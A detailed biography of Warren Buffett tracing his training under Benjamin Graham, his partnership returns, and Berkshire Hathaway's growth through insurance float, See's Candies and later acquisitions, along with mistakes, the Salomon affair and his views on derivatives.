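# Warren Buffett: a professional biography, from Benjamin Graham's student to chairman of Berkshire Hathaway

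## What did Buffett learn from Benjamin Graham, and how did he use it in his partnership?

Warren Edward Buffett (30 August 1930 – 1 December 2026) was an American investor who turned Berkshire Hathaway Inc., a struggling textile company, into a conglomerate worth more than $1 trillion. He ran private investment partnerships in Omaha, Nebraska, from 1956 to 1969. He took control of Berkshire in 1965 and became its chairman in 1970. He stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2025 and retired as chairman on 18 September 2026. He remained a director and chairman emeritus until his death at 96, which Berkshire Hathaway (2026) announced the same day. His fortune by then exceeded $160 billion, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Warren Buffett, billionaire investor of Berkshire Hathaway, dies at 96* (2026).

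### Training

Buffett grew up in Omaha. His father, Howard Buffett, was a stockbroker who won a seat in Congress in 1942. At 11, Buffett bought three shares of Cities Service, an oil and gas company, and sold them too soon. He wanted to skip college, but his father overruled him. He entered the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 1947, left after two years and finished his degree at the University of Nebraska.

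Biographical sources differ on whether he took that degree in 1950 or 1951. The earlier year fits his record better, because Harvard Business School rejected him in the spring of 1950 and he was in Benjamin Graham's class at Columbia by early 1951. Buffett (1984) recalled in *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville* that he met Bill Ruane, a fellow student, in that class.

Graham managed an investment fund, taught at Columbia Business School and had written *Security Analysis* (1934) with his colleague David Dodd. Buffett came across *The Intelligent Investor*, Graham's later book for general readers, while finishing his degree at Nebraska. He chose Columbia because Graham taught there, according to Mashayekhi (2021). He was in the class of 1951 (Hu and Mirafzal, 2026), and Columbia Business School reports that Graham gave him an A+.

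That year he learned that Graham sat on the board of GEICO, a car insurer. He took a train to Washington on a Saturday and knocked on the door of its headquarters until a janitor let him in. Lorimer Davidson, a vice president, spent hours explaining the insurance business to him, and Buffett then bought his first GEICO shares. Graham's fund had invested in the company in 1948, after larger investment houses declined a stake that the founding investors wanted to sell. A case study by the investment site MOI Global puts GEICO's expenses at about 25% of premiums, at times 10 to 15 percentage points below those of its competitors.

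Buffett offered to work for Graham without pay, but Graham refused. Buffett then sold securities at his father's firm in Omaha until 1954, when Graham hired him as an analyst at his fund, Graham-Newman Corporation. Buffett stayed until Graham retired in 1956.

### Graham's method

Graham began from the fact that a share is part of a business, so a buyer should ask what the whole business is worth and what fraction of it the share represents. Someone buying an entire company would hardly care whether the deal closed on a Monday or whether the price had risen the week before, and Graham saw no reason for the buyer of a hundred shares to think differently.

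A market price is therefore only an offer. In *The Intelligent Investor*, Graham imagined a business partner called Mr. Market, who names a price every day at which he will buy your share or sell you his. His moods swing widely, so some of his prices are foolish, and you can ignore him for as long as you like. A falling price doesn't harm an owner who doesn't need to sell, and it may help one who wants to buy more.

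To know which offers to accept, an investor needs an estimate of what the business is worth to its owner, independent of its current share price. Graham called this intrinsic value and estimated it mainly from published accounts. The calculation was sometimes very easy. In a 1993 talk to Columbia students, quoted by MOI Global, Buffett recalled finding a bus company in New Bedford, the Union Street Railway, whose shares sold for about $45 when it held $120 a share in cash and had no liabilities.

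Most businesses are harder to value, and the estimate may be wrong. Graham therefore looked for a margin of safety, a gap between the estimated intrinsic value and the price paid, to protect the buyer against error. This approach, usually called value investing, means buying a security for clearly less than a careful estimate of what the underlying business is worth.

One of Buffett's early purchases shows how a margin of safety worked in practice. In his *Second Annual Letter to Limited Partners*, Buffett mentioned an unnamed holding that made up 10% to 20% of his portfolios. A year later he identified it as Commonwealth Trust, a small New Jersey bank. It earned about $10 a share but paid no dividend, and the shares had traded at about $50. Buffett put its intrinsic value at $125 a share, conservatively figured, and bought about 12% of the bank at an average of $51. If the true value had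 been 40% below his estimate, the shares would still have been worth $75. He sold at $80, when he estimated the value at $135. With the same 40% error, the new owner would have paid $80 for shares worth $81, which left almost no margin.

This way of thinking conflicts with beta, a standard measure of risk in academic finance. Beta measures how strongly a share's price moves with the market, so a share that has fallen sharply can look riskier than before. Buffett's counterexample was the Washington Post Company, which the market valued at $80 million in 1973, although he estimated that its assets would have sold for at least $400 million. A further fall to $40 million might have raised its beta, but anyone buying at that price would have had more protection. This argument depends on the $400 million estimate being sound. An investor who misjudges a business may mistake a justified low price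 for a bargain, which is why Graham wanted a wide gap between price and estimated value.

### The partnership and its terms

Back in Omaha, Buffett used Graham's method to invest other people's money. From 1956 to 1969 he ran investment partnerships, known collectively as the Buffett Partnership. The first opened on 5 May 1956 with $105,000 from seven limited partners, who supplied capital but took no part in decisions. Four were relatives and three were close friends. Buffett, as general partner, put in $100.

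My Money Blog quotes Buffett as saying that under his first terms he took half of any gain above 4% and bore a quarter of any loss, with no limit on what he might owe. The Co. Letter, a newsletter, gives the same split from the 1956 partnership certificate. By 1961 new partners could choose among three other arrangements. Buffett replaced them all with one set of terms when he merged the separate partnerships into Buffett Partnership, Ltd. at the start of 1962. Under the new terms, the partners received the first 6% each year, and he received a quarter of any gain above that.

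Take a partner who had $100,000 in the fund in 1966, when it gained 20.4%. The gain was $20,400, of which the first $6,000 belonged to the partner. Buffett took a quarter of the remaining $14,400, or $3,600. The partner kept $16,800, a return of 16.8%, exactly the figure Buffett reported for limited partners that year. The same gain would have cost the partner very different amounts under the earlier terms:

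| Terms | Partner's share before any fee | Buffett's share of the rest | Fee on a $20,400 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partnership, 1956 | 4% | One half | $8,200 |
| First option before the merger | 6% | One third | $4,800 |
| Second option before the merger | 4% | One quarter | $4,100 |
| Third option before the merger | None | One sixth | $3,400 |
| Buffett Partnership, Ltd., from 1962 | 6% | One quarter | $3,600 |

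In a year when the fund broke even, Buffett earned nothing, and the partner's $6,000 shortfall counted against his later fees. If the fund gained 20% the following year, he would have earned a quarter of $8,000 instead of a quarter of $14,000. The many hedge funds that charge 2% of assets plus 20% of profits would have collected $2,000 in the break-even year. The 1962 terms dropped Buffett's promise to cover part of the partners' losses. Instead, he pledged not to buy marketable securities outside the fund, in which he and his wife held $1,025,000 of the initial $7,178,500.

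In January 1963 Buffett set out "Ground Rules" that told his partners how to judge him. They should compare his results with the Dow Jones Industrial Average (the Dow), an index of 30 large American companies, over at least three years and preferably five. He guaranteed no return and refused to forecast the market. He considered a year good if the fund lost less than the Dow.

### Sanborn Map

Buffett sorted his investments into three kinds. "Generals" were cheap shares that he held until the price recovered. "Work-outs" depended on an announced event such as a merger or liquidation. In "control" situations, he bought enough of a company to influence it. Sanborn Map is the best documented example of a control situation.

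Sanborn published such detailed maps of American cities that a fire insurer could look up a building's roofing or the nearest hydrant. For 75 years it had a near monopoly. In the 1950s insurers began to adopt a rival method of assessing risks, and Sanborn's annual profit from maps fell from more than $500,000 in the late 1930s to less than $100,000 in 1958 and 1959. Since the 1930s, however, the company had been investing its spare profits in stocks and bonds.

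In his letter on 1960, Buffett compared Sanborn's share price with its investments per share in 1938 and 1958. In 1938 a share cost $110 and included about $20 of investments, so buyers were paying $90 for the map business. In 1958 a share cost $45 and included $65 of investments, which valued the map business at minus $20 a share, although it still made a profit. The company's totals support his $65 figure, since about $7 million of securities divided among 105,000 shares is roughly $67 each.

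A discount like this can last if shareholders have no way to reach the assets. Nine of Sanborn's fourteen directors came from the insurance industry, which bought the maps, and these nine owned 46 shares between them. The board had cut the dividend five times in eight years while the portfolio grew. Buffett bought about 15,000 shares from the widow of a former president, added more on the open market until he and his associates held about 24,000, and allied with two other groups of unhappy shareholders. The three groups held 46,000 shares in total. By the end of 1959 Sanborn accounted for about 35% of his partnerships' assets.

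The directors resisted, though the company's managers supported him. To avoid a contested shareholder vote, the two sides agreed that any shareholder who wanted to leave could swap Sanborn shares for securities from the portfolio at fair value. Holders of about 72% of the stock accepted. The map business kept a reserve of more than $1.25 million in bonds, and the swap avoided over $1 million in potential capital gains tax.

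Buffett's own figure for the stock exchanged is 72%, not the 77% often given in later accounts. His share counts do support those accounts' figures of 23% of the company held by his side and 44% by the three groups. Those accounts also give his return as 50% in two years. He stated no return in the letter, but 50% is plausible because a buyer who paid $45 and received $65 of securities gained 44% even with the maps valued at nothing.

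Buffett liked to repeat Graham's remark that the market is a voting machine in the short run and a weighing machine in the long run. At Sanborn, it took a boardroom fight for the shares' value to be recognized. He did something similar at Dempster Mill, a Nebraska maker of farm equipment, where he took majority control in 1961 at an average price of about $28 a share. He valued the shares at $35, well below their book value of $75, by taking 40% off inventories and 15% off unpaid customer bills. The company then turned much of its inventory into cash, and within about a year he expected the same formula to value the shares at $50 or more.

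### Results, and the decision to stop

The yearly figures below are percentages, and the Dow figures include dividends. For the years before 1962, Buffett recalculated the limited partners' returns as if the later fee terms had applied.

| Year | Partnership before fees | Limited partners | Dow | Limited partners' lead over the Dow (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10.4 | 9.3 | −8.4 | 17.7 |
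| 1958 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 38.5 | −6.3 |
| 1959 | 25.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.9 |
| 1960 | 22.8 | 18.6 | −6.2 | 24.8 |
| 1961 | 45.9 | 35.9 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| 1962 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −7.6 | 19.5 |
| 1963 | 38.7 | 30.5 | 20.6 | 9.9 |
| 1964 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| 1965 | 47.2 | 36.9 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| 1966 | 20.4 | 16.8 | −15.6 | 32.4 |
| 1967 | 35.9 | 28.4 | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| 1968 | 58.8 | 45.6 | 7.7 | 37.9 |
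| 1969 | 6.8 | 6.6 | −11.6 | 18.2 |
| Compound annual rate | 29.5 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 |

The partnership never had a losing year, and its limited partners trailed the Dow only in 1958. Over the 13 years, $10,000 invested in the Dow would have grown to about $25,000, while $10,000 invested with Buffett would have grown to about $160,000 after his fees. These results rely partly on Buffett's own valuations of the companies the partnership controlled, because those companies had no meaningful market price.

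Buffett also departed from Graham's method. Graham spread his money widely, but in 1965 Buffett added a rule that let him put up to 40% of the fund into one security. His holding in American Express, which he did not name in the letters, reached that limit. In 1967 he wrote that he still considered himself part of the "quantitative school", which chooses investments by the figures, but that his most profitable ideas had come from judging the quality of a business.

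In the same October 1967 letter, he lowered his target from ten percentage points a year above the Dow to five points above it or 9% a year, whichever was less. Obvious bargains had become scarce, and investors were chasing ever shorter-term results. The fund, at about $65 million, had also become too large for many of the small companies he used to buy. Above all, he no longer wanted to devote himself entirely to beating an index. Earlier that year, he had told partners that he would avoid businesses where technology "away over my head" was crucial to the decision.

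The next year was his best. Even so, he announced in May 1969 that he would retire from the partnership, explaining that he could not help competing as long as he published a record: "The only way to slow down is to stop." Partners received most of their money in cash, along with their share of two companies the fund controlled, one of which was Berkshire. He recommended Bill Ruane, his classmate from Graham's course, to those who wanted another manager.

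### Skill or luck: the 1984 speech

Fifteen years later Buffett used Ruane's record, along with several others, to defend Graham's teaching. In May 1984 Columbia marked the fiftieth anniversary of *Security Analysis* with a contest between Buffett and Michael Jensen, a professor at the University of Rochester. Jensen defended the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all available information, so no method of choosing shares can reliably beat the market. He pointed out that if enough people flip coins, a few will call many flips in a row correctly by chance, and that star investors may owe their success to luck in the same way.

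Buffett adopted the coin-flipping example. Suppose 225 million Americans each bet a dollar on a daily coin flip, and the losers drop out. After twenty days, about 215 people will have called every flip correctly and turned a dollar into more than $1 million. Orangutans would do just as well. But if 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, an observer would want to know what the keeper was feeding them. Buffett argued that a disproportionate number of successful investors similarly shared Graham's ideas.

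The argument fails if members of the cluster copied one another, because a hundred people repeating one person's calls count as one case. Buffett therefore stressed how little their holdings overlapped. Walter Schloss, a colleague from Graham-Newman, usually owned more than 100 stocks and earned 21.3% a year before fees over 28 years, against 8.4% for the Standard & Poor's 500 index. Charlie Munger, later Buffett's partner at Berkshire, held very few stocks and earned 19.8% a year before fees from 1962 to 1975, against 5.0% for the Dow. In 1973 Schloss lost 8% and Munger almost 32%, which would be hard to explain if they had owned the same shares.

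A more serious objection is that Buffett chose his examples after the fact. Among thousands of fund managers, anyone can pick out a handful of winners and find something they have in common. Buffett knew the problem well. In a 1975 memo on the Washington Post's pension fund, which Gandel (2013) published, he had used coin-flipping to mock managers who mistook a lucky streak for wisdom.

Buffett replied that he had picked these people out long before their full records existed, the last of them more than fifteen years earlier. He said that if he had just searched through thousands of records, his audience should ignore his argument. He could account for nearly all of Graham-Newman's junior employees: there were four in his time, and all three whose results he could trace had beaten the market. The evidence for Ruane is even stronger because Buffett put his judgment in writing beforehand. In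 October 1969 he told his partners that Ruane was probably among the few managers who could beat the average by as much as four points a year. Ruane's Sequoia Fund, which opened in 1970, returned 17.2% a year after its management fee up to early 1984, against 10.0% for the index.

The reply answers the objection about hindsight better than it shows that Graham's method explains the results. Munger and two others on the list had not studied under Graham and came to his ideas through Buffett or Munger. Buffett also said he had judged the investors on intellect, character and temperament as well as on what they had learned, so their success might reflect his eye for talent as much as the method. His claim that they took far less risk than average fits some of them poorly. Munger did worse than the Dow in both 1973 and 1974, when the index fell by 13.1% and 23.1%.

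Some economists still attributed such records to chance. In 1995 William Sharpe, a Nobel laureate in finance, called Buffett a "three-sigma event", meaning a rare outlier that a large enough population will produce. But most of the individual investors on the 1984 list kept beating the market afterwards, usually by smaller margins, and Buffett could not have chosen them for those later results.

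## How did a failing textile company become a trillion-dollar conglomerate?

When Buffett closed the fund, his partners received shares in two companies, one of which was Berkshire. Two New England textile makers, Berkshire Fine Spinning Associates and Hathaway Manufacturing, had merged in 1955 to form the company, which had fourteen plants and 10,000 employees. The textile industry was already moving south, and over the next seven years the company closed nine plants and lost 37% of its net worth. Berkshire was worth about $1.2 trillion when Buffett died, according to Inquisitr's *Warren Buffett, investor known as the 'Oracle of Omaha,' dies at 96* (2026).

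### Taking control

The plant closures attracted Buffett. When Berkshire shut a mill, it sometimes used the proceeds to buy back its own shares, so anyone who had bought cheaply could expect a chance to sell for more. Buffett's partnership bought its first shares in December 1962 at about $7.50 each. Berkshire then had working capital (cash, inventories and unpaid customer bills, less short-term debts) of $10.25 a share and a book value, the net worth shown in its accounts, of $20.20 a share. Buffett compared such a purchase to picking up a discarded cigar butt with one free puff left in it. He told the story in a fiftieth-anniversary letter of February 2015, issued with *Berkshire's Performance vs. the S&P 500*, the company's yearly table of results.

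In 1964 Buffett had a chance to sell his partnership's Berkshire shares at a profit. Seabury Stanton, who ran Berkshire, asked what price the partnership would accept. Buffett said $11.50 and Stanton agreed, but on 6 May Stanton wrote to all the shareholders and offered $11.375. The partnership owned about 7% of the company, so the difference would have cost it roughly $14,000. Annoyed, Buffett refused the offer and bought more shares. By April 1965 the partnership held 392,633 of the remaining 1,017,547 shares, or 39%. It took control at a board meeting in early May, and Stanton lost his job.

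Buffett Partnership (1966) put the first purchase of Berkshire shares at $7.60 each and the average cost of the whole holding at $14.86, compared with working capital of about $19 a share at the end of 1965. The shares were still cheap by Graham's measure, but the textile business needed all of Berkshire's $22 million net worth to operate, and the company owed its bank another $2.5 million. Buffett could have turned the discount into cash only by closing the mills, which he kept open.

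Buffett later called his refusal to sell "monumentally stupid". Stanton's offer would have given the partnership a return of about 40% a year. Instead, Buffett had put more than a quarter of the partnership's capital into a poor business that he knew little about. Two good years followed, and the company owed no income tax on its profits because of earlier losses. He then struggled with the mills for 18 years before closing them in 1985. In 1975 he bought another New England textile company, Waumbec Mills, which also failed.

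Buffett thought he had made a costlier mistake in 1967, when he had Berkshire buy an insurer that he could have bought through the partnership. The partnership by then owned 61% of Berkshire, so the other 39% of a fine business went to shareholders to whom he owed nothing. He estimated that this cost his partners about $100 billion. That estimate assumes the partnership would have built the same conglomerate, although he wound it up less than three years later. Partners could withdraw their money, whereas Berkshire's shareholders could only sell their shares to someone else. This left the company's capital intact, which was a considerable advantage for a plan that took decades.

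### Insurance and float

The insurer was National Indemnity, a small Omaha company. Its owner, Jack Ringwalt, came to Buffett's office wanting to sell, and they had a deal fifteen minutes later. Berkshire paid $8.6 million for National Indemnity and a small sister company. The two men drew up the page-and-a-half contract without lawyers. No public accounting firm had ever audited either company.

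Buffett wanted an insurer because customers pay premiums up front and the insurer pays claims later, sometimes decades later in workers' compensation cases. In the meantime, the insurer can invest this money, called float, for its own benefit. Claims drain the float and new premiums refill it, so the total stays fairly steady as long as the insurer keeps selling policies. Berkshire's float grew from $39 million in 1970 to $1.6 billion in 1990 and $65.8 billion in 2010. It reached $176 billion at the end of 2025, according to Berkshire Hathaway's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

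The cost of float depends on how well the insurer sets its prices. If an insurer holds $100 million of float and its premiums exceed its claims and expenses by $2 million in a year, customers have in effect paid it to hold their money. If it loses $3 million on its policies, the float has cost 3%, which may still be cheaper than a bank loan, but if it loses $10 million, it would have done better to borrow.

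Competition pushes many insurers into losses of this kind. Berkshire made a profit on its policies in each of the twelve years to 2014, a total of $24 billion, not counting what it earned by investing the float. In 2025 claims and expenses used up 87.1 cents of each dollar of premiums in its property and casualty business, compared with an average of 92.2 cents over twenty years. Berkshire also had very bad years. In 2001 it faced claims from the September 11 attacks and had also priced policies too low, and its float cost almost 13%.

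Another advantage of float over a loan is that no lender can suddenly demand it back. Buffett avoided policies that customers could cash in at will, and in 2015 he expected that any decline in float would be at most 3% a year. Berkshire could therefore hold on to its investments through a crash. Because it also kept far more capital than its insurance rivals and had income from other businesses, it could put much of its money into shares, while most insurers had to keep mainly to bonds. Over three weeks in the autumn of 2008, when other companies were running out of cash, Berkshire supplied American businesses with $15.6 billion.

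Berkshire kept its profits and paid no dividend as long as each dollar it kept was likely to add more than a dollar to its market value. Its subsidiaries sent their spare cash to Omaha, where Buffett decided what to buy with it. If they had been separate companies, they would have had to pay that cash out to shareholders, who would have owed tax on it before they could reinvest. Berkshire could use the cash from a business with no room to grow to buy another with plenty of room.

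BNSF, a freight railroad that Berkshire bought in 2010 at a valuation of $34.5 billion, is a large-scale example of the cycle. In 2025 it sent $4.4 billion to the parent company, and the insurers sent $29 billion. By then Berkshire had 51 businesses outside insurance and about 387,800 employees. Its head office had a staff of 25 in 2014 and did not ask subsidiaries to submit budgets. The subsidiaries' independence helped Buffett buy family companies, because he could promise the owners that Berkshire would keep the business and its people and not load it with debt for a later sale.

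### Charlie Munger and See's Candies

Float gave Buffett money to invest, and Charlie Munger influenced what he bought with it. Munger grew up in Omaha and worked as a boy in Buffett's grandfather's grocery store, but the two did not meet until 1959, when a local doctor introduced them. Munger was then a lawyer in Los Angeles, and he made his first substantial money building apartments. He became Berkshire's vice chairman in 1978 and kept the post until he died in November 2023 at 99. Berkshire's announcement of Buffett's death prominently featured their partnership, according to *Warren Buffett, billionaire Berkshire Hathaway icon, dead at 96* (Hanson, 2026).

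Munger advised Buffett to stop buying fair businesses at wonderful prices and "buy wonderful businesses at fair prices". A fair business bought cheaply gives one profit, and then the investor has to find another bargain. Someone with a small sum can do this many times, but few bargains are big enough to matter to a large company. A mediocre business also makes a poor permanent holding, since its owner has to keep putting money in just to maintain it.

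See's Candies, a Californian maker and retailer of boxed chocolates, was the first big test of this advice. In 1972 the family that owned it asked for $30 million. Munger thought it was worth that much, but Buffett would pay no more than $25 million. Even that made him uneasy, because it was three times the company's net tangible assets (its shops, equipment, stock and cash, less its debts). The family accepted. The buyer was Blue Chip Stamps, a trading-stamp company that Berkshire later absorbed and in which Buffett, Munger and Berkshire all had large stakes at the time.

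See's earned about $4 million a year before tax on only $8 million of tangible assets, and its customers were loyal enough that it could raise prices without losing them. If all prices doubled, See's would need about $8 million more in equipment and inventory to keep selling the same amount of candy, and its profit would rise to $8 million. A mill that earned the same $4 million on $40 million of assets would need another $40 million to maintain its output, and competition might stop it from raising its prices at all.

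By the end of 2014, See's had earned $1.9 billion before tax and needed only $40 million of additional investment. Buffett tried many times to expand the candy business with its own profits and mostly failed, so he put the money into other companies. He also learned from See's how much a strong brand could be worth, and he said this lesson led him to many other profitable investments.

Berkshire's Coca-Cola shares, which it bought mainly in the late 1980s, are the best-known example. They cost $1.3 billion and were worth $28 billion at the end of 2025. That year's dividends came to $816 million, or 63% of the original cost. Buffett had long avoided technology companies, but between late 2016 and mid-2018 he spent $36 billion on 5.2% of Apple. In his letter on 2020, he reported that Berkshire had sold $11 billion of those shares, but its stake had risen to 5.4% because Apple had bought back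 so many of its own shares. Berkshire later sold most of the holding. The 1.6% it still had at the end of 2025 had cost $6.3 billion and was worth $62 billion.

Buffett called Munger the architect of today's Berkshire and himself the general contractor. Munger's account, which Berkshire Hathaway also quoted, credited "one thoughtful leader". Buffett's description is probably too modest. In 1951 he had put 65% of his savings into GEICO because he thought it a terrific business, and his largest partnership holding was American Express. He would also have had to move away from cigar butts sooner or later as his funds grew. Still, he hesitated over $5 million at See's and bought Waumbec three years later, so he evidently needed to hear Munger's advice more than once.

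### The long-term return

From 1965 to 2025, Berkshire's shares gained an average of 19.7% a year, against 10.5% for the S&P 500 with dividends included. At those rates, $1 would grow over 61 years to about $60,994 in Berkshire and $462 in the index. The comparison favors the index because its figures ignore tax, while Berkshire paid corporate tax on its profits and gains. Berkshire has pointed out that a company that simply owned the index and paid the tax due would have fallen substantially behind it over the years.

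Few shareholders could have earned that return without being alarmed at times. The shares fell 48.7% in 1974, and fell by about half from their peak two other times before 2015. In 1999, during the boom in internet shares, Berkshire's shares fell 19.9% while the index gained 21.0%.

Berkshire's lead over the index also came from the earlier decades. One dollar invested at the end of 2014 would have grown to about $3.30 in Berkshire by the end of 2025 and to about $4 in the index. Buffett had warned in his anniversary letter that the company had become too large to repeat its past gains. He still expected it to do slightly better than the average American company, but it fell short of that over those eleven years.

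Part of the record came from investing other people's money alongside the shareholders' own. In *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Heje Pedersen tried to measure how much. They used Berkshire's monthly share returns from 1976 to 2017, its balance sheets, and the shareholdings it reported to regulators. Over that period, Berkshire's shares beat Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) by 18.6 percentage points a year, while the market as a whole beat them by 7.5.

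The three economists estimated Berkshire's leverage at about 1.7 to 1, or $1.70 of investments for every dollar of shareholders' money. Much of the extra 70 cents came from float, which on average had cost less than the government paid to borrow. If investments return 10% and the extra 70 cents costs 2%, shareholders earn 17% minus 1.4%, or 15.6%. But leverage cannot explain the whole record. The same ratio applied to the market's 7.5% gives less than 13%, well short of Berkshire's 18.6%.

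To explain the rest, they compared Berkshire's returns with those of shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets, shares whose prices moved less than the market, and shares in profitable, stable companies. All three groups had tended to do better than their risk would suggest, and Berkshire's returns had moved with theirs. After adjusting only for Berkshire's exposure to the market, the economists found an unexplained gain of about 13 percentage points a year. When they also adjusted for its preference for cheap, safe, high-quality shares, about 5 points remained, and the yearly results varied so much that they could not rule out chance as the cause.

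They concluded that Buffett's success was neither luck nor magic. All three worked at AQR, an investment firm that sells funds built on such groupings, so the conclusion suited their business. It also relies on hindsight, because researchers identified some of these patterns decades after Buffett had begun to profit from them, and an investor in 1976 could not have bought a fund that followed them. Buffett had to work out for himself which kinds of shares to own, find a cheap and stable way to finance them, and keep to his choice in years like 1999. The economists also found that Berkshire's holdings in listed companies had done better than the businesses it owned outright, which suggests that his choice of shares contributed more than his influence on managers. That comparison is less certain, because wholly owned businesses have no market price and the economists had to infer their value.

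### Failures and disputes

Buffett and Munger first drew regulators' attention in the 1970s. Wesco Financial, a Californian savings and loan company, planned a merger on terms that the two men thought were bad for its shareholders. They persuaded the family with the main stake to oppose the merger, and after it collapsed Blue Chip Stamps bought Wesco shares above the market price. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated whether Blue Chip had propped up the price. Blue Chip settled in 1976 without admitting or denying wrongdoing and paid about $115,000 to people who had sold Wesco shares. Buffett and Munger later simplified their overlapping companies.

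The Salomon affair was far more dangerous. Berkshire had invested $700 million in Salomon, a Wall Street bank, in 1987. Four years later the bank admitted that a trader had used customers' names without permission to buy more government bonds at auction than the rules allowed. Its senior managers had known about one false bid for months without reporting it. Buffett took over as interim chairman in August 1991 and cooperated fully with investigators. In testimony to Congress, he warned the bank's employees, "lose a shred of reputation for the firm, and I will be ruthless." The bank paid $290 million to settle the case in 1992 and escaped criminal charges. Travelers Group bought it for about $9 billion in 1997. Berkshire played the clip of Buffett's testimony at its annual meetings for more than 25 years.

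Buffett made several of his worst purchases with Berkshire's own shares. In 1993 he bought Dexter Shoe for $433 million in shares, and foreign competition soon made the company worthless. By early 2015 those shares were worth about $5.7 billion, which is a better measure of the loss. At the end of 1998 he issued 272,200 shares to buy General Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), increasing the number of Berkshire shares by almost 22%. General Re had priced many of its policies too low, and it was largely responsible for the high cost of Berkshire's float in 2001. It recovered, and Buffett called it a gem in his letter for 2014. Two years later he still described the share issue as a terrible mistake, because he had paid too much for a good business.

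General Re's dealings also led to a criminal case. In 2000 and 2001, some of its executives helped AIG, another insurer, make its reserves for future claims look $500 million larger through a reinsurance contract that transferred no real risk. A jury convicted four former General Re executives and one from AIG in 2008. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2011, and the five avoided a second trial by reaching agreements with prosecutors. General Re paid $92 million in 2010 to settle its part. Investigators interviewed Buffett as a witness and did not accuse him of any offense.

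Buying good businesses did not protect Buffett from overpaying, either. In 2020 Berkshire wrote down the value of its businesses by $11 billion, almost entirely because he had overestimated the future profits of Precision Castparts, an aircraft-parts maker, when Berkshire bought it in 2016.

Kraft Heinz had the kind of famous brands Buffett had learned to value at See's. In 2013 Berkshire joined 3G Capital, an investment firm known for cutting costs, in buying Heinz, a decision Buffett called a "no-brainer" in his shareholder letter for 2014. Heinz merged with Kraft in 2015. Four years later the combined company reduced the stated value of its brands and other assets by $15.4 billion, and Buffett admitted that Berkshire had paid too much for Kraft. Fortune (2026) reported that Berkshire had written down its stakes in Kraft Heinz and the oil company Occidental Petroleum by a further $4.5 billion.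 Greg Abel, Buffett's successor as chief executive, told shareholders in February 2026 that the return on Kraft Heinz had been "well short of adequate".

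## Why did people listen when Buffett spoke about AI?

Buffett usually admitted his mistakes himself, in his annual letter or on stage at the annual meeting. Both reached an audience far beyond Berkshire's shareholders, and people came to expect his opinion on subjects well outside investing. Journalists widely quoted his warnings about AI from 2023 onwards, although he said he knew nothing about the subject.

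### The annual letters

Buffett had written letters to his partners since the 1950s, and he kept writing them at Berkshire. The first letter he signed as chairman covered 1970, and the last covered 2024. Carol Loomis, a journalist at *Fortune*, edited the annual reports from 1977, according to *2024 Berkshire Hathaway Annual Meeting* (Kass, 2024).

A typical letter explained how the main businesses had done, what Berkshire had bought and why, and what had gone wrong. Buffett often added a general lesson, such as how insurers make money or how accounts can mislead. He said he wrote as if to his sisters, who were intelligent but not experts in finance. In his last letter, he noted that he had used the words "mistake" or "error" 16 times in the letters for 2019 to 2023, and that many other huge companies had used neither word.

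Anyone could read Buffett's letters to shareholders free on Berkshire's website, and they amounted to a course in business from someone with an exceptional record. In 1997 Lawrence Cunningham, a law professor, arranged extracts by subject in a book, *The Essays of Warren Buffett*. Professional investors also read the letters for hints about what Buffett might buy next. Because the old letters stayed online, readers could compare what he had said with what happened afterwards.

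### The annual meetings

In the 1970s a handful of shareholders attended Berkshire's annual meeting in the cafeteria at National Indemnity. By 2008 the meeting drew about 31,000 people to an Omaha arena, and for years attendance exceeded 40,000, according to the Associated Press's *Crowd shrinks as Berkshire Hathaway's new CEO leads the annual meeting*. Buffett called it "Woodstock for capitalists". He and Munger answered questions for hours before a brief session of formal business.

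Buffett did not see the questions beforehand. Shareholders asked some at microphones in the arena, and journalists chose others from those shareholders had sent in. Kass, a finance professor who took notes in 2024, counted 37 questions. They ranged from car insurance in Florida to what Buffett would do with one more day with Munger.

Yahoo Finance began streaming Berkshire's annual meeting live in 2016. The business news channel CNBC, which also put recordings of the meetings since 1994 online, later took over the broadcast. Because the broadcast was live, a spontaneous answer in Omaha could become international news the same day. Some of Buffett's best-known remarks on AI were answers of this kind, including his 2024 reply to an audience member who asked how AI would affect traditional industries.

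### Derivatives and the 2008 crisis

Buffett's reputation for judging danger owed much to his annual letter for 2002, in which he called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction". A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate, a share index or whether a borrower defaults. Berkshire had acquired a derivatives dealer when it bought General Re, and Buffett was trying to close it. After ten months of winding down, the dealer still had 14,384 contracts with 672 other parties. By the end of 2005, the closure had cost Berkshire $404 million.

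Some of these contracts ran for decades and had no market price. Each side valued them with its own model, so both could report a profit on the same contract for years. Buffett worried even more about collateral, the cash or securities one side hands over as a guarantee. Many contracts required a company to supply more if its credit rating fell. A company in trouble would then need cash just when it had least, and the shortage could lead to another downgrade. Because a few large dealers owed one another enormous sums, one failure could bring down others.

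Much of this happened to the insurer AIG in September 2008. AIG had sold contracts that promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. When rating agencies downgraded AIG, the buyers of those contracts demanded more collateral than it could raise, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

Buffett had described the mechanism of the crisis more than five years earlier but had not predicted its date or cause. He later told the official inquiry that he had not foreseen how far house prices would fall. Berkshire was also the largest shareholder in Moody's, one of the agencies that had rated mortgage securities far too highly.

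By 2008 Berkshire was selling derivatives itself. It collected $4.9 billion in exchange for promising to pay if four share indexes stood below their starting levels on dates many years away. At the end of that year it valued this liability at $10 billion. Critics accused Buffett of hypocrisy. He replied that the buyers had paid in advance and that few could demand collateral, so falling markets could not force Berkshire to find cash suddenly. His reply was consistent with the argument in his letter, though not with the slogan people remembered from it.

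Buffett made a very different public judgment at the height of the financial crisis, in an article titled "Buy American. I Am." that *The New York Times* printed on 17 October 2008. He wrote that he was moving his personal money, apart from his Berkshire shares, out of government bonds and into American shares. His rule was to be fearful when others were greedy and greedy when others were fearful. He said he had no idea where share prices would be in a month or a year, but he expected them to rise well before the economy recovered.

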